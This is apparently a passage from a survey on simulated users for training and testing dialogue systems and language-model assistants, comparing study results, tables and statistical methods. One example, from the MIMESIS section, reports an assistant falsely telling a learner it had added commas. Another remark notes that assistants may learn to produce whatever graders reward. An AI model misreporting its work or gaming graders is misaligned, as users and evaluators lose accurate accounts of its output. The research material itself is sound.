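|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
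| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, one network for everything | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The system that solved the most tasks for people had the second-lowest matched score. Across the six systems, matched scores were practically useless for predicting how many tasks a system solved for people (rank correlation about −0.1). The average score over the other five simulators was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Six systems is a small sample, but a correlation that high would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

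Tests with simulators again overstated the differences between policies. The policy trained on the learned simulator with retrieved sentences succeeded in only 23% to 30% of dialogues with the three agenda-based simulators, but it solved 82% of people's tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness of such policies to particular user acts, especially asking whether anything else is available. The agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking this question, while the learned simulators asked it less often. People also asked it, but presumably not in most dialogues.

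The agenda-based users choose their acts in the same way and differ only in their sentences, so comparing them also isolates the effect of wording. When tested with the user that retrieves real sentences, the policy trained on that user succeeded in 90% of dialogues, and the policy trained on templates succeeded in 54%. Unlike the 2016 manager, these policies received the words of the user's message as part of the state, so unfamiliar wording could directly cause errors.

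How well a simulator covered the test users' behaviour therefore mattered more in these studies than whether it had learned its own behaviour from data. Simulators that produced realistic-looking dialogues did not necessarily train better policies. Ten volunteers who read simulated dialogues gave the learned user with templates the best overall rating, 4.74 out of 5, and the agenda-based user with retrieved sentences only 3.74, but the policy trained with the agenda-based user performed better with people.

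### Language-model assistants that differ only in their simulated user

In these older comparisons, the simulators often differed in several ways at once. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, varied only the simulated user in training. All their assistants started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, and all the simulators used in training came from one 14-billion-parameter model.

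Four simulated users served in training:

- The plain role-player receives a goal and writes every user message, including the first.
- The role-player with a real opening takes its first message from a real person's conversation and makes up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also has a real opening, and in each conversation it gets a randomly chosen manner, such as impatient, careless in typing or prone to side questions.
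- The learned simulator is the same model after fine-tuning on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

A training run contained about 100,000 conversations, each with at most five user turns. After each conversation, two other language models graded the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their grades was the reward. The graders knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation.

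Suh and colleagues then tested the four trained assistants and the untrained one with all four simulated users and a second learned simulator. That second simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer ChatGPT models, and was not used to train the assistants. The table shows the graders' average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, each with a statistical margin of 0.4 points or less.

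| Test user | Untrained assistant | Trained on plain role-player | Trained on role-player with real opening | Trained on role-player with personas | Trained on learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
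| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-player scores 88.5 with that role-player and 72.9 with the learned simulator, a drop of 15.6 points. The untrained assistant drops too, by 7.6 points, so about half of the fall reflects a harder user. The other 8 points arise because training raised the score by 20.0 points with the role-player but only 12.0 with the learned simulator. Training with the learned simulator raised the score by 21.6 points with that simulator and 20.2 with the plain role-player.

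Most of this would not have shown up in a matched test. The two assistants score 88.5 and 88.7 with the plain role-player but are 9.6 points apart with the learned simulator. Suh and colleagues write that assistants trained on role-players stay within 1.0 point of the best assistant when tested with role-playing users, but this is true only when each is tested with the role-player it was trained on. The assistant trained on the plain role-player trails by 4.6 and 5.0 points with the other two, so even a real opening message or a few personas are enough to reveal its weakness.

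The second learned simulator is about as hard for the untrained assistant as the first. The assistant trained on the learned simulator scores about the same with both, while the one trained on personas loses 3.5 points. The first assistant's advantage therefore does not depend on being tested with the same simulator it was trained on. However, both simulators learned by the same method from users of the same website, so this is weaker evidence than a test with an independently built simulated user would provide.

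The difference also depends on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the learned simulator with the one trained on the role-player with a real opening. When the role-player was the test user, the gap between them stayed about the same at all conversation lengths. When the learned simulator was the test user, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the assistant trained on the role-player fell much faster. One would expect this if mistakes with unfamiliar messages compound. But these averages compare conversations of different lengths, not successive turns of the same conversations, so some of the decline may be because longer conversations involved harder tasks or an assistant that had already gone wrong.

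A separate test used neither the simulated users nor the graders from training. WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with real people, in which the assistant writes only the final reply. Three other language models checked each reply against a list of about eleven requirements written for that conversation. The assistant trained on the plain role-player won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, with ties counted as half. The win rate was 59.9% with the real opening, 61.3% with personas, and 68.4% with the learned simulator. These four assistants rank in the same order in the learned simulator's row of the table.

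Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the simulator learned from people. With the persona role-player, two newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters led to win rates of 60.0% and 63.3%, statistically no better than 61.3%. With learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that assistants trained against learned simulators outperformed those trained against prompted ones.

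Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It was given the beginnings of real conversations, wrote one reply to each, and received a grade for that reply only. On WildBench, it beat all the assistants trained on role-players, with win rates between 57.3% and 63.0%, and was level with the one trained on the learned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to real conversations. The assistant trained without a simulator scored 80.9 in simulated conversations with each of the two learned users, slightly below the 82.5 and 82.8 of the assistant trained on the learned simulator. A developer who has real conversations to train on may gain little or nothing from adding a role-playing simulator.

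### The test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then tested three of the assistants with real users: the untrained one, the one trained on the plain role-player, and the one trained on the learned simulator. They recruited 283 people through Prolific, a service for online studies. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and chose the subject from a list so that it would be familiar.

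Participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-player against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
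| Trained on learned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained on learned simulator against trained on plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training on the plain role-player gave no detectable benefit when people judged the assistant, although it had raised the matched score by 20 points. People preferred the assistant trained on the learned simulator to the untrained one, but only in 58% of comparisons. Some found the untrained assistant's short replies better suited to a short blog post.

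The design may understate how much the assistants differ in longer conversations. Both assistants continued from the reply the participant had chosen, so one that had just given a poor answer continued from the other's better one, and mistakes had less chance to accumulate than in ordinary use. The win rate of the assistant trained on the learned simulator still tended to rise in later turns, but there were too few choices per turn to be sure of the trend.

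The choice of task, by contrast, probably favoured the assistant trained on the learned simulator. On WildBench, its largest advantage over the assistant trained on the plain role-player was in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The difference in mathematics and programming was not statistically significant, so a study in which people used the assistants for those tasks might have found no preference.

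### What a cross-user test can stand in for

The cross-user table correctly predicted that people would like the assistant trained on the learned simulator best. It also predicted that the assistant trained on the plain role-player would be clearly better than the untrained one (72.9 against 60.9 with the learned simulator as the test user), but people did not notice an improvement.

A likely reason is that Suh and colleagues changed the user in this test but kept the two grader models from training. An assistant can learn to produce what those graders reward, such as long, neatly structured replies, which raises its scores with any user. With different graders, on WildBench, the same assistant had a small advantage over the untrained one. The problem is less serious in a task such as restaurant booking, where a program can check whether the system met the user's goal. For open-ended conversation,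 a cross-user test should also change the graders.

Changing the simulator also does not reveal a mistake that all the simulators share. In the 2005 study by Schatzmann and colleagues, all three learned policies opened the dialogue by requesting all four slots at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the slots still unknown. The handcrafted systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers may answer only part of such a question, and the speech recogniser is more likely to misrecognise a long reply. None of the three user models represented these problems, so no score in the table could reflect them. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that all three policies scored highly partly because the simulated users were too cooperative.

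More test users help if they differ in relevant ways. The nine test users in *MIMESIS* provide a stronger check than a single additional one. But an average over several simulators depends on which ones the researcher includes. Shi and colleagues' average gives equal weight to three agenda-based and three learned users. A set with five agenda-based users would have made the policies trained on learned simulators look even worse.

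Random variation between training runs is another reason for caution. Kreyssig and colleagues' five policies trained on the agenda-based user averaged 45.5% with the learned simulator, but the best reached 71.5%. Results from a single run per simulator could therefore be very misleading. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator from the 3-billion-parameter model. They repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got the same order on WildBench, which makes an accidental result less likely. Both models are small by current standards, and it remains open whether a much stronger assistant would be as sensitive to its simulated user.

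Cross-user tests are therefore most safely used to reject policies and to choose between versions before a trial with people. They cannot show how large an advantage people will notice, and in the studies with people, the advantage was usually smaller than the tests had indicated.

Recorded dialogues can also be used to check a policy without a new trial. If the policy is good, dialogues that followed it more closely should have gone better. Schatzmann and colleagues measured how closely each system in their recordings had followed a learned policy. An action scored 1 if it was the policy's first choice in that state, 1/2 if it was the second, 1/3 if it was the third, and so on. The average over a dialogue was its similarity score.

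Across 643 dialogues with real people, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy. This is the same order as in the cross-user test, but even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The method also provides little information about actions that the recorded systems never took, such as opening with a request for all four slots.

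## What simulated users leave out, and what adding it achieves

To find out which behaviours a simulated user lacks, researchers give people and simulated users the same tasks and compare the conversations. A cross-user test can show that a policy depends too much on its simulated user, but it can't identify the missing behaviour.

### The same 165 tasks for people and language models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated users on $\tau$-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. The agent has to look up and change database records while following the company's rules, and a program then checks the final records. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models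 play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

They measured similarity to people with an index that runs from 0 to 100 and averages six components. Four components concern behaviour and rest on simple counts, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks". If a count is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, it scores

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages and people in 29.0%, which gives a score of 7.

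The fifth component compares answers to a survey about the agent. The sixth compares task outcomes. For this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into levels of difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{people}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{people}}(b)$ are the agent's success rates at level $b$ with simulated users and with people, and $w_b$ is the share of tasks at that level. In the table, the scores for people measure how well separate groups of participants agreed. The last column gives the best score among the 31 simulators on each component.

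| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions, objections | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
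| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Task outcomes | 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most human-like simulator overall. A hypothetical simulator with the best score on every component would still reach only about 82. Communication style accounts for about 42% of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall, and ratings for another 23%. GPT-5.1, the language model that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely as a rater, gave the agent much higher scores than people did for human-likeness, and higher scores for willingness to use it again.

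The score for reactions to errors is an imperfect measure of them because it counts words and phrases in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

How users reveal information probably matters more to the agent than their politeness. In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, the look-up failed, and the return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in a full sentence, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, the agent succeeded with 63.6% of people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

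These rates depend on the program's check of the database, and people often disagreed with it. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. The higher rates with simulated users therefore show that the agent reached the expected records more easily, but they don't show that it would satisfy more customers.

The human conversations in the comparison are also somewhat artificial. The participants were playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out conversations in which they played it badly. Real customers may well be less cooperative than the participants whose conversations were kept.

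A more capable language model does not necessarily make a more realistic user. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Learning from real users did not guarantee realism either. UserLM-8B, the simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its difficulty following detailed role instructions. It had learned from open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, which gave it little practice in playing a customer with a fixed set of facts.

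### Errors that cancel out in the average

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched user models between two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

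To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the user, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulated user, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks that always failed with the simulated user, but with only 39.0% on the tasks that had succeeded in three of five runs.

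Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues selected them. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and the task then counts as one it never solves. New runs would probably have brought the simulated result closer to the human one. The selection method doesn't explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks, but that shortfall was measured on only three tasks.

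The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The simulated success rate of 50% was close to the agent's average success with the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.

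Among adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors for these groups, between 15.6 and 18.9 points, are uncertain because each group had only about 40 participants with four tasks each, or about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples this small, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 7 points by chance.

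Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but 24.5% of those with people. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, who had misunderstood something or done only part of the task. The experiment may have caused some of these mistakes, since a participant can misread an instruction sheet, while a real customer usually knows which item to return. Even so, an agent that practises with simulated users will have less experience with customers who are confused or mistaken.

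Simulated users may also be too attentive. In a recorded conversation cited in *MIMESIS*, an assistant told an English learner that it had added missing commas, although its corrections contained none. The learner thanked it and moved on. Three leading language models, asked to write the learner's reply, all pointed out inconsistencies in the corrections. An agent trained with such users can rely on them to report its mistakes.

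### Searching for missing behaviour

Most of the counts in Zhou and colleagues' index are averages. If every simulated user were polite in 15.3% of messages, the simulator would match the human average exactly, even if some people were always polite and most never were. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often whole patterns of behaviour occur in real and simulated users.

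Researchers took samples of 5,000 conversations about coding and writing from WildChat. For each conversation, a language model summarised what the user wanted, and a simulator then pursued the same goal with a new assistant. Another language model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, covering how the user made requests, responded to the assistant and gave background information, as well as the user's writing style and dialogue acts. An embedding model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the descriptions from both real and simulated conversations into a single set of 500 groups.

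Each group represents a pattern of behaviour. If a group contains many real users and few simulated ones, the simulator is missing that pattern. To identify the pattern, Mehri and colleagues looked for words that were common in the group's descriptions but rare elsewhere.

They summarised the differences with several measures. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in group $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated users, two of these are

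$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(real‖simulated) rises most when the simulator rarely produces something that people often do, and KL(simulated‖real) rises most when it often produces something that people rarely do. Suppose 30% of real users, but only 5% of simulated users, start with a vague request and add details later, while everyone else states everything at once. The first divergence is then 0.32 nats and the second 0.20, so the larger problem is that too few simulated users start with a vague request.

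A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two distributions by how far each is from their average, and is 0 when they are identical. On coding, two samples of real users differed by 0.028. The closest simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, HumanLM-opinion and GPT-5.4, differed from real users by 0.246 to 0.248, and the worst of the 24 simulators by 0.608. On writing, the two samples of real users differed by 0.020, and the simulators differed from real users by 0.411 to 0.660. The simulators came fairly close to real users in how they made requests and gave background, but less close in style and dialogue acts.

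Part of this gap may exist because the real users talked to ChatGPT while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people might have reacted differently to Qwen. The grouping seems sound. When 15 people saw three behaviour descriptions, two of them from the same group, they picked out the third 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A simulator's realism can depend heavily on the task. HumanLM-opinion was among the best simulators in Mehri and colleagues' coding test but came last of 31 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, with an index of 46.9. Developers therefore need to check a simulator's realism again before using it for a different kind of conversation.

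Mehri and colleagues also found that combining two simulators with complementary behaviour matched the distribution of real users' behaviour more closely than either simulator did alone. If one simulator is too terse and another too talkative, a mixture can contain both kinds of user in realistic proportions. But most of the simulators behaved similarly, so adding another at random may achieve little. A mixture also can't contain behaviour that none of its simulators produce.

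### Telling a simulator to be difficult

The profile in Shah and colleagues' 2016 simulator could already make the simulated user aggressive or succinct. A developer can ask a language model for such behaviour in ordinary words, but the model may not produce it the way people do.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They prompted it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, object, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

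Seshadri and colleagues changed less, telling GPT-4o to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. They also tested giving the simulated user a name and home city from a particular country, which reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because they re-sorted the 18 tasks by difficulty after each change using only a few new runs. After the politeness instruction, 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

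Other researchers have designed difficult users more systematically. *MIMESIS* describes work by Shim and colleagues (2025), who introduced four difficult patterns of interaction but made sure the user still supplied the information the task required. Otherwise, a simulated customer might never reveal the order number. Every attempt would fail and earn about the same return, so the agent could learn little. Chopra and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for personas that behave like people and leave the task intact. Training on the resulting conversations made agents more robust.

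### A simulator trained on 13 difficult behaviours

MIMESIS, by a team mostly at Meta, trained a simulator to behave in difficult ways instead of relying on a prompt. The simulator began as a 9-billion-parameter language model, which was trained to predict people's next messages in 21.2 million examples. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, it practised 13 behaviours by reinforcement learning.

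| Behaviour | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard never stated |
| Moving goalposts | Adds requirements once the assistant has made progress |
| Refusing to clarify | Answers a question partly or not at all |
| Persistence | Keeps asking for something after hearing that it is impossible |
| Blame | Leaves out information, then faults the assistant for not guessing it |
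| Switching | Turns to a new aim before the first is settled |
| Stacking constraints | Adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution |
| False premise | Treats a wrong or unsupported claim as fact |
| Impatience | Complains without saying what is wrong |
| Abandonment | Drops a request before it is settled |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without noting the change |
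| Overloading | Puts many demands into one message |
| Belittling | Uses insulting or entitled language |

The list of behaviours reflects the team's predefined categories more than the data. GPT-5.6 searched the 2,155 conversations for uncooperative behaviour, using the 16 categories and an "other" option. It recorded 862 instances and placed only four under "other". The team then merged some categories and dropped one that never occurred, which left the final 13 behaviours. The 16 categories may have covered almost everything, or the model may have favoured the categories it was given.

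The search also covered only uncooperative behaviour. A friendly user who asks a question the designer didn't expect, such as how expensive Sakoon is, fits none of the 13 descriptions. The simulator might still produce such a question, because it was trained on millions of human messages, but this part of its training doesn't specifically encourage it.

In the behaviour training, the simulator played customers in support scenarios with known facts and rules. Two thirds of the scenarios called for one of the 13 behaviours, and the rest called for none, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time. GPT-5.5 graded whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a suitable point ($p$), how natural the conversation was ($n$) and whether it was consistent with the scenario ($c$). The reward was

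$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

and was halved if the user announced the behaviour instead of showing it. If each grade runs from 0 to 1, a customer who contradicts the scenario completely can still earn 0.9. In practice, consistency barely changed during training.

The behaviour training made the simulator more like people. On a version of Zhou and colleagues' index without the survey ratings, it scored 80.2 with this training and 73.9 without it, while people scored 91.8. Both versions had learned from the same large collection of human messages, so that collection alone does not explain the improvement.

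But the simulator can overdo a trait. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a desk lamp and is reluctant to share personal information. The person who played this role asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, and then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away. The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator kept refusing and eventually asked to be transferred. A smaller version hesitated and then cooperated, much as the person had.

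### How difficult the new user is

A simulated user for training should also make tasks about as hard as real users do. According to *MIMESIS*, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users on $\tau$-bench, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by three leading language models. With the MIMESIS simulator, success rates across difficulty levels were much closer to those with real users, with a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 played the user.

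This comparison may be flawed. The 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the reference scores for human behaviour also match theirs. If the MIMESIS team reused those human conversations, part of the gap of about 20 points comes from comparing a newer agent with an older one. People might also have succeeded more often with GPT-5.5, in which case a simulator that GPT-5.5 succeeds with about 64% of the time is harder to serve than real people. Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, avoids this problem because it used the same agent for both.

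### What agents gain from it

The MIMESIS team then trained agents from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One practised with GPT-5.5 as the user, another with the MIMESIS simulator, and a third with the MIMESIS simulator plus coaching. For the coaching, another language model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages after each conversation and wrote notes on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the agent's replies that these notes made more probable.

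The table shows the agents' average scores with nine simulated users they had not trained with. The first column of scores covers eight kinds of task, and the second covers only the customer-service tasks from $\tau$-bench. The averages for the untrained agent and for customer service are calculated from the results for each test user.

| Agent | All eight kinds of task | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
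| Untrained | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 14.1 |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 15.6 |
| Trained with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 14.3 |

Training with GPT-5.5 raised the overall average by 7.6 points, and using MIMESIS instead raised it by another 3.4. MIMESIS did better with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, so its advantage does not come from one favourable choice of user. Coaching added 1.6 points more on average, but this gain reflects better feedback rather than a wider range of user behaviour.

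In customer service, where the comparisons with people took place, the benefit is much less clear. MIMESIS led GPT-5.5 by only 1.4 points, and the agent trained with GPT-5.5 did better with two of the nine test users and equally well with two others. With coaching, the lead almost disappeared. The largest relative gain was in the FunctionGym environment, where the average rose from 6.3 to 20.5.

The comparison also does not show how much the 13 behaviours contributed, because GPT-5.5 and the MIMESIS simulator differ in almost everything, including size and the human data they learned from. To isolate the behaviours' effect, the team would have to train another agent with the version of the simulator that was not trained to produce them.

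All nine test users were also language models. They may share habits that people lack and never do some things that real users do. In Suh and colleagues' study, higher scores with simulated users did not always mean that people preferred the assistant, so it is unknown whether people would notice the 3.4 points that MIMESIS adds.

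## Testing with a fixed set of simulated users

A researcher needs two simulated users that differ only in one behaviour to see how its absence affects a policy. Shah and colleagues built such a pair for their 2016 experiment. They also tested every version of the policy on the same 1,000 simulated users, which makes small differences between versions easier to detect.

### Two simulators that differ in one act

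Sim2, the simulator used in the tests, can use every user act. Sim1 can use all of them except `confirm`, the act for checking whether an offered restaurant meets one of the user's constraints. For example, "Does Sakoon have a lunch menu?" becomes `confirm(restaurant_name=Sakoon, meal=lunch)`. The right answer is an `inform` act with the same two slots.

A policy trained only with Sim1 first encounters confirm in the test. It already uses inform, though, because Sim1's users ask for facts with request acts, as in the question about Sakoon's prices. It only has to learn to answer confirm with inform, which is probably easier than learning an entirely new action.

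Shah and colleagues also wrote a rule-based dialogue manager that handles both simulators perfectly, so it can serve as the reference policy in a cross-user test. Because this manager answers every confirm question correctly, a learned policy's wrong answers can't be due to a harder user.

### What a seed fixes

Shah and colleagues drew a single list of 1,000 pairs of goal and profile, named it EvalSeeds, and used it to test every version of the policy. After every 2,000 training dialogues, they switched learning off and ran 1,000 test dialogues with Sim2. With learning on, the policy would have changed during the test and could have learned from the test users.

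A seed fixes who the user is and what they want, such as a terse, cooperative user looking for a cheap Indian lunch near Mountain View. The conversation can still vary because the simulator makes random choices at every turn, such as how many acts to issue at once, and so does a policy that samples its actions. The same policy can therefore get slightly different scores in two tests on EvalSeeds.

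The conversations also diverge as soon as two policies act differently. If one policy asks about the price range and the other offers the restaurant Sakoon, only the second policy's user has a restaurant to ask about.

A seed can fix the random events in a dialogue as well as the user's goal and profile. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) uses a simulator that takes every random number it needs as input. If the researcher lists these numbers in advance for each test dialogue, the same action in the same situation always has the same consequence. Two policies can then be tested with the same random numbers as well as the same users, a technique known as common random numbers.

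Even so, the simulator can use the same number for different decisions when it talks to two policies. Suppose that with one policy, the third number on the list decides whether the user answers a question about location. If the other policy makes an early offer that causes the simulator to use an extra number, the third number decides something else. Using a separate list for each kind of decision, with one number per turn, keeps the two dialogues aligned for longer. But once the dialogues differ, the same number applies to different situations and the benefit fades.

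### Comparing policies on the same seeds

Some goals are harder than others for any policy, for instance when only one restaurant in the database matches. If two policies are tested on different random users, one may get more of the hard goals by chance. Testing both on the same seeds removes this source of error. Suppose policies A and B produce these results on 1,000 seeds:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
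|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 840 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 70 |

A succeeds in 90% of dialogues and B in 87%. On 910 seeds both have the same result, so the 3-point difference comes entirely from the other 90. If A alone succeeds on $n_A$ seeds and B alone on $n_B$, out of $n$ in total, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_A + n_B - \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{90 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 0.94 \text{ points}$$

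If each policy had faced its own 1,000 random users, with success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, it would be

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} \approx 1.43 \text{ points}$$

Without pairing, each policy would need about 2,280 test dialogues to match the precision of the paired test. If the standard errors stayed the same, a 2-point difference would be 2.1 standard errors with pairing, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 1.4 without it.

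The gain from pairing depends on how often the two policies succeed and fail on the same seeds. If their results were unrelated, both would succeed on about 783 seeds, A alone on 117 and B alone on 87, and the paired standard error would also be 1.43 points. Fixing only the goal and profile will usually give a standard error in between. The researcher has to keep the result for every seed, because the paired standard error can't be calculated from the two success rates alone.

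Pairing can also help in the search for a good policy. In *Policy Search Using Paired Comparisons*, Strens and Moore (2002) tried it on two control problems, including the standard one of driving an underpowered car up a hill. Paired tests improved the search, and varying the number of trials from one comparison to the next made learning faster.

### Why the average hides the failure

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of ordinary dialogues, and 5% of test dialogues contain a confirm question. If half of the dialogues with a confirm question fail, overall success is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 88%. In an unpaired comparison with 1,000 dialogues in each group, a drop from 90% to 88% is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

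The failure is much clearer in the 50 affected dialogues alone. A policy that handled confirm questions as well as everything else would succeed in 90% of them, and this one succeeds in 50%. With 50 dialogues per policy, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so the difference is nearly five standard errors. It is 20 times larger than the difference across all the test dialogues, while the standard error is only about six times larger, even though the sample is 20 times smaller.

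However, 50 dialogues give only a rough estimate of how bad the failure is. If half of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 385 affected dialogues, or 7,700 test dialogues if 5% contain the question. Researchers can run fewer test dialogues by making the simulated users ask the question more often. To estimate overall success, they then weight the affected dialogues back down to 5%.

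Shah and colleagues score the affected turns separately. The simulated user marks each of the policy's replies to a confirm question +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Turn-level accuracy is the share of these marks that are positive, so 45 right replies out of 60 give 75%.

In their experiment, the task-completion rate hides the failure even more than in the 5% example. A dialogue counts as successful if the manager offers a restaurant that meets all the user's constraints. Sim2 carries on as if nothing had happened when it gets a wrong answer to a confirm question, so the dialogue can still succeed if the manager responds to the lunch question by offering Sakoon again and Sakoon does serve lunch. A real caller might have given up, so a high completion rate with Sim2 is weak evidence that people would tolerate such mistakes.

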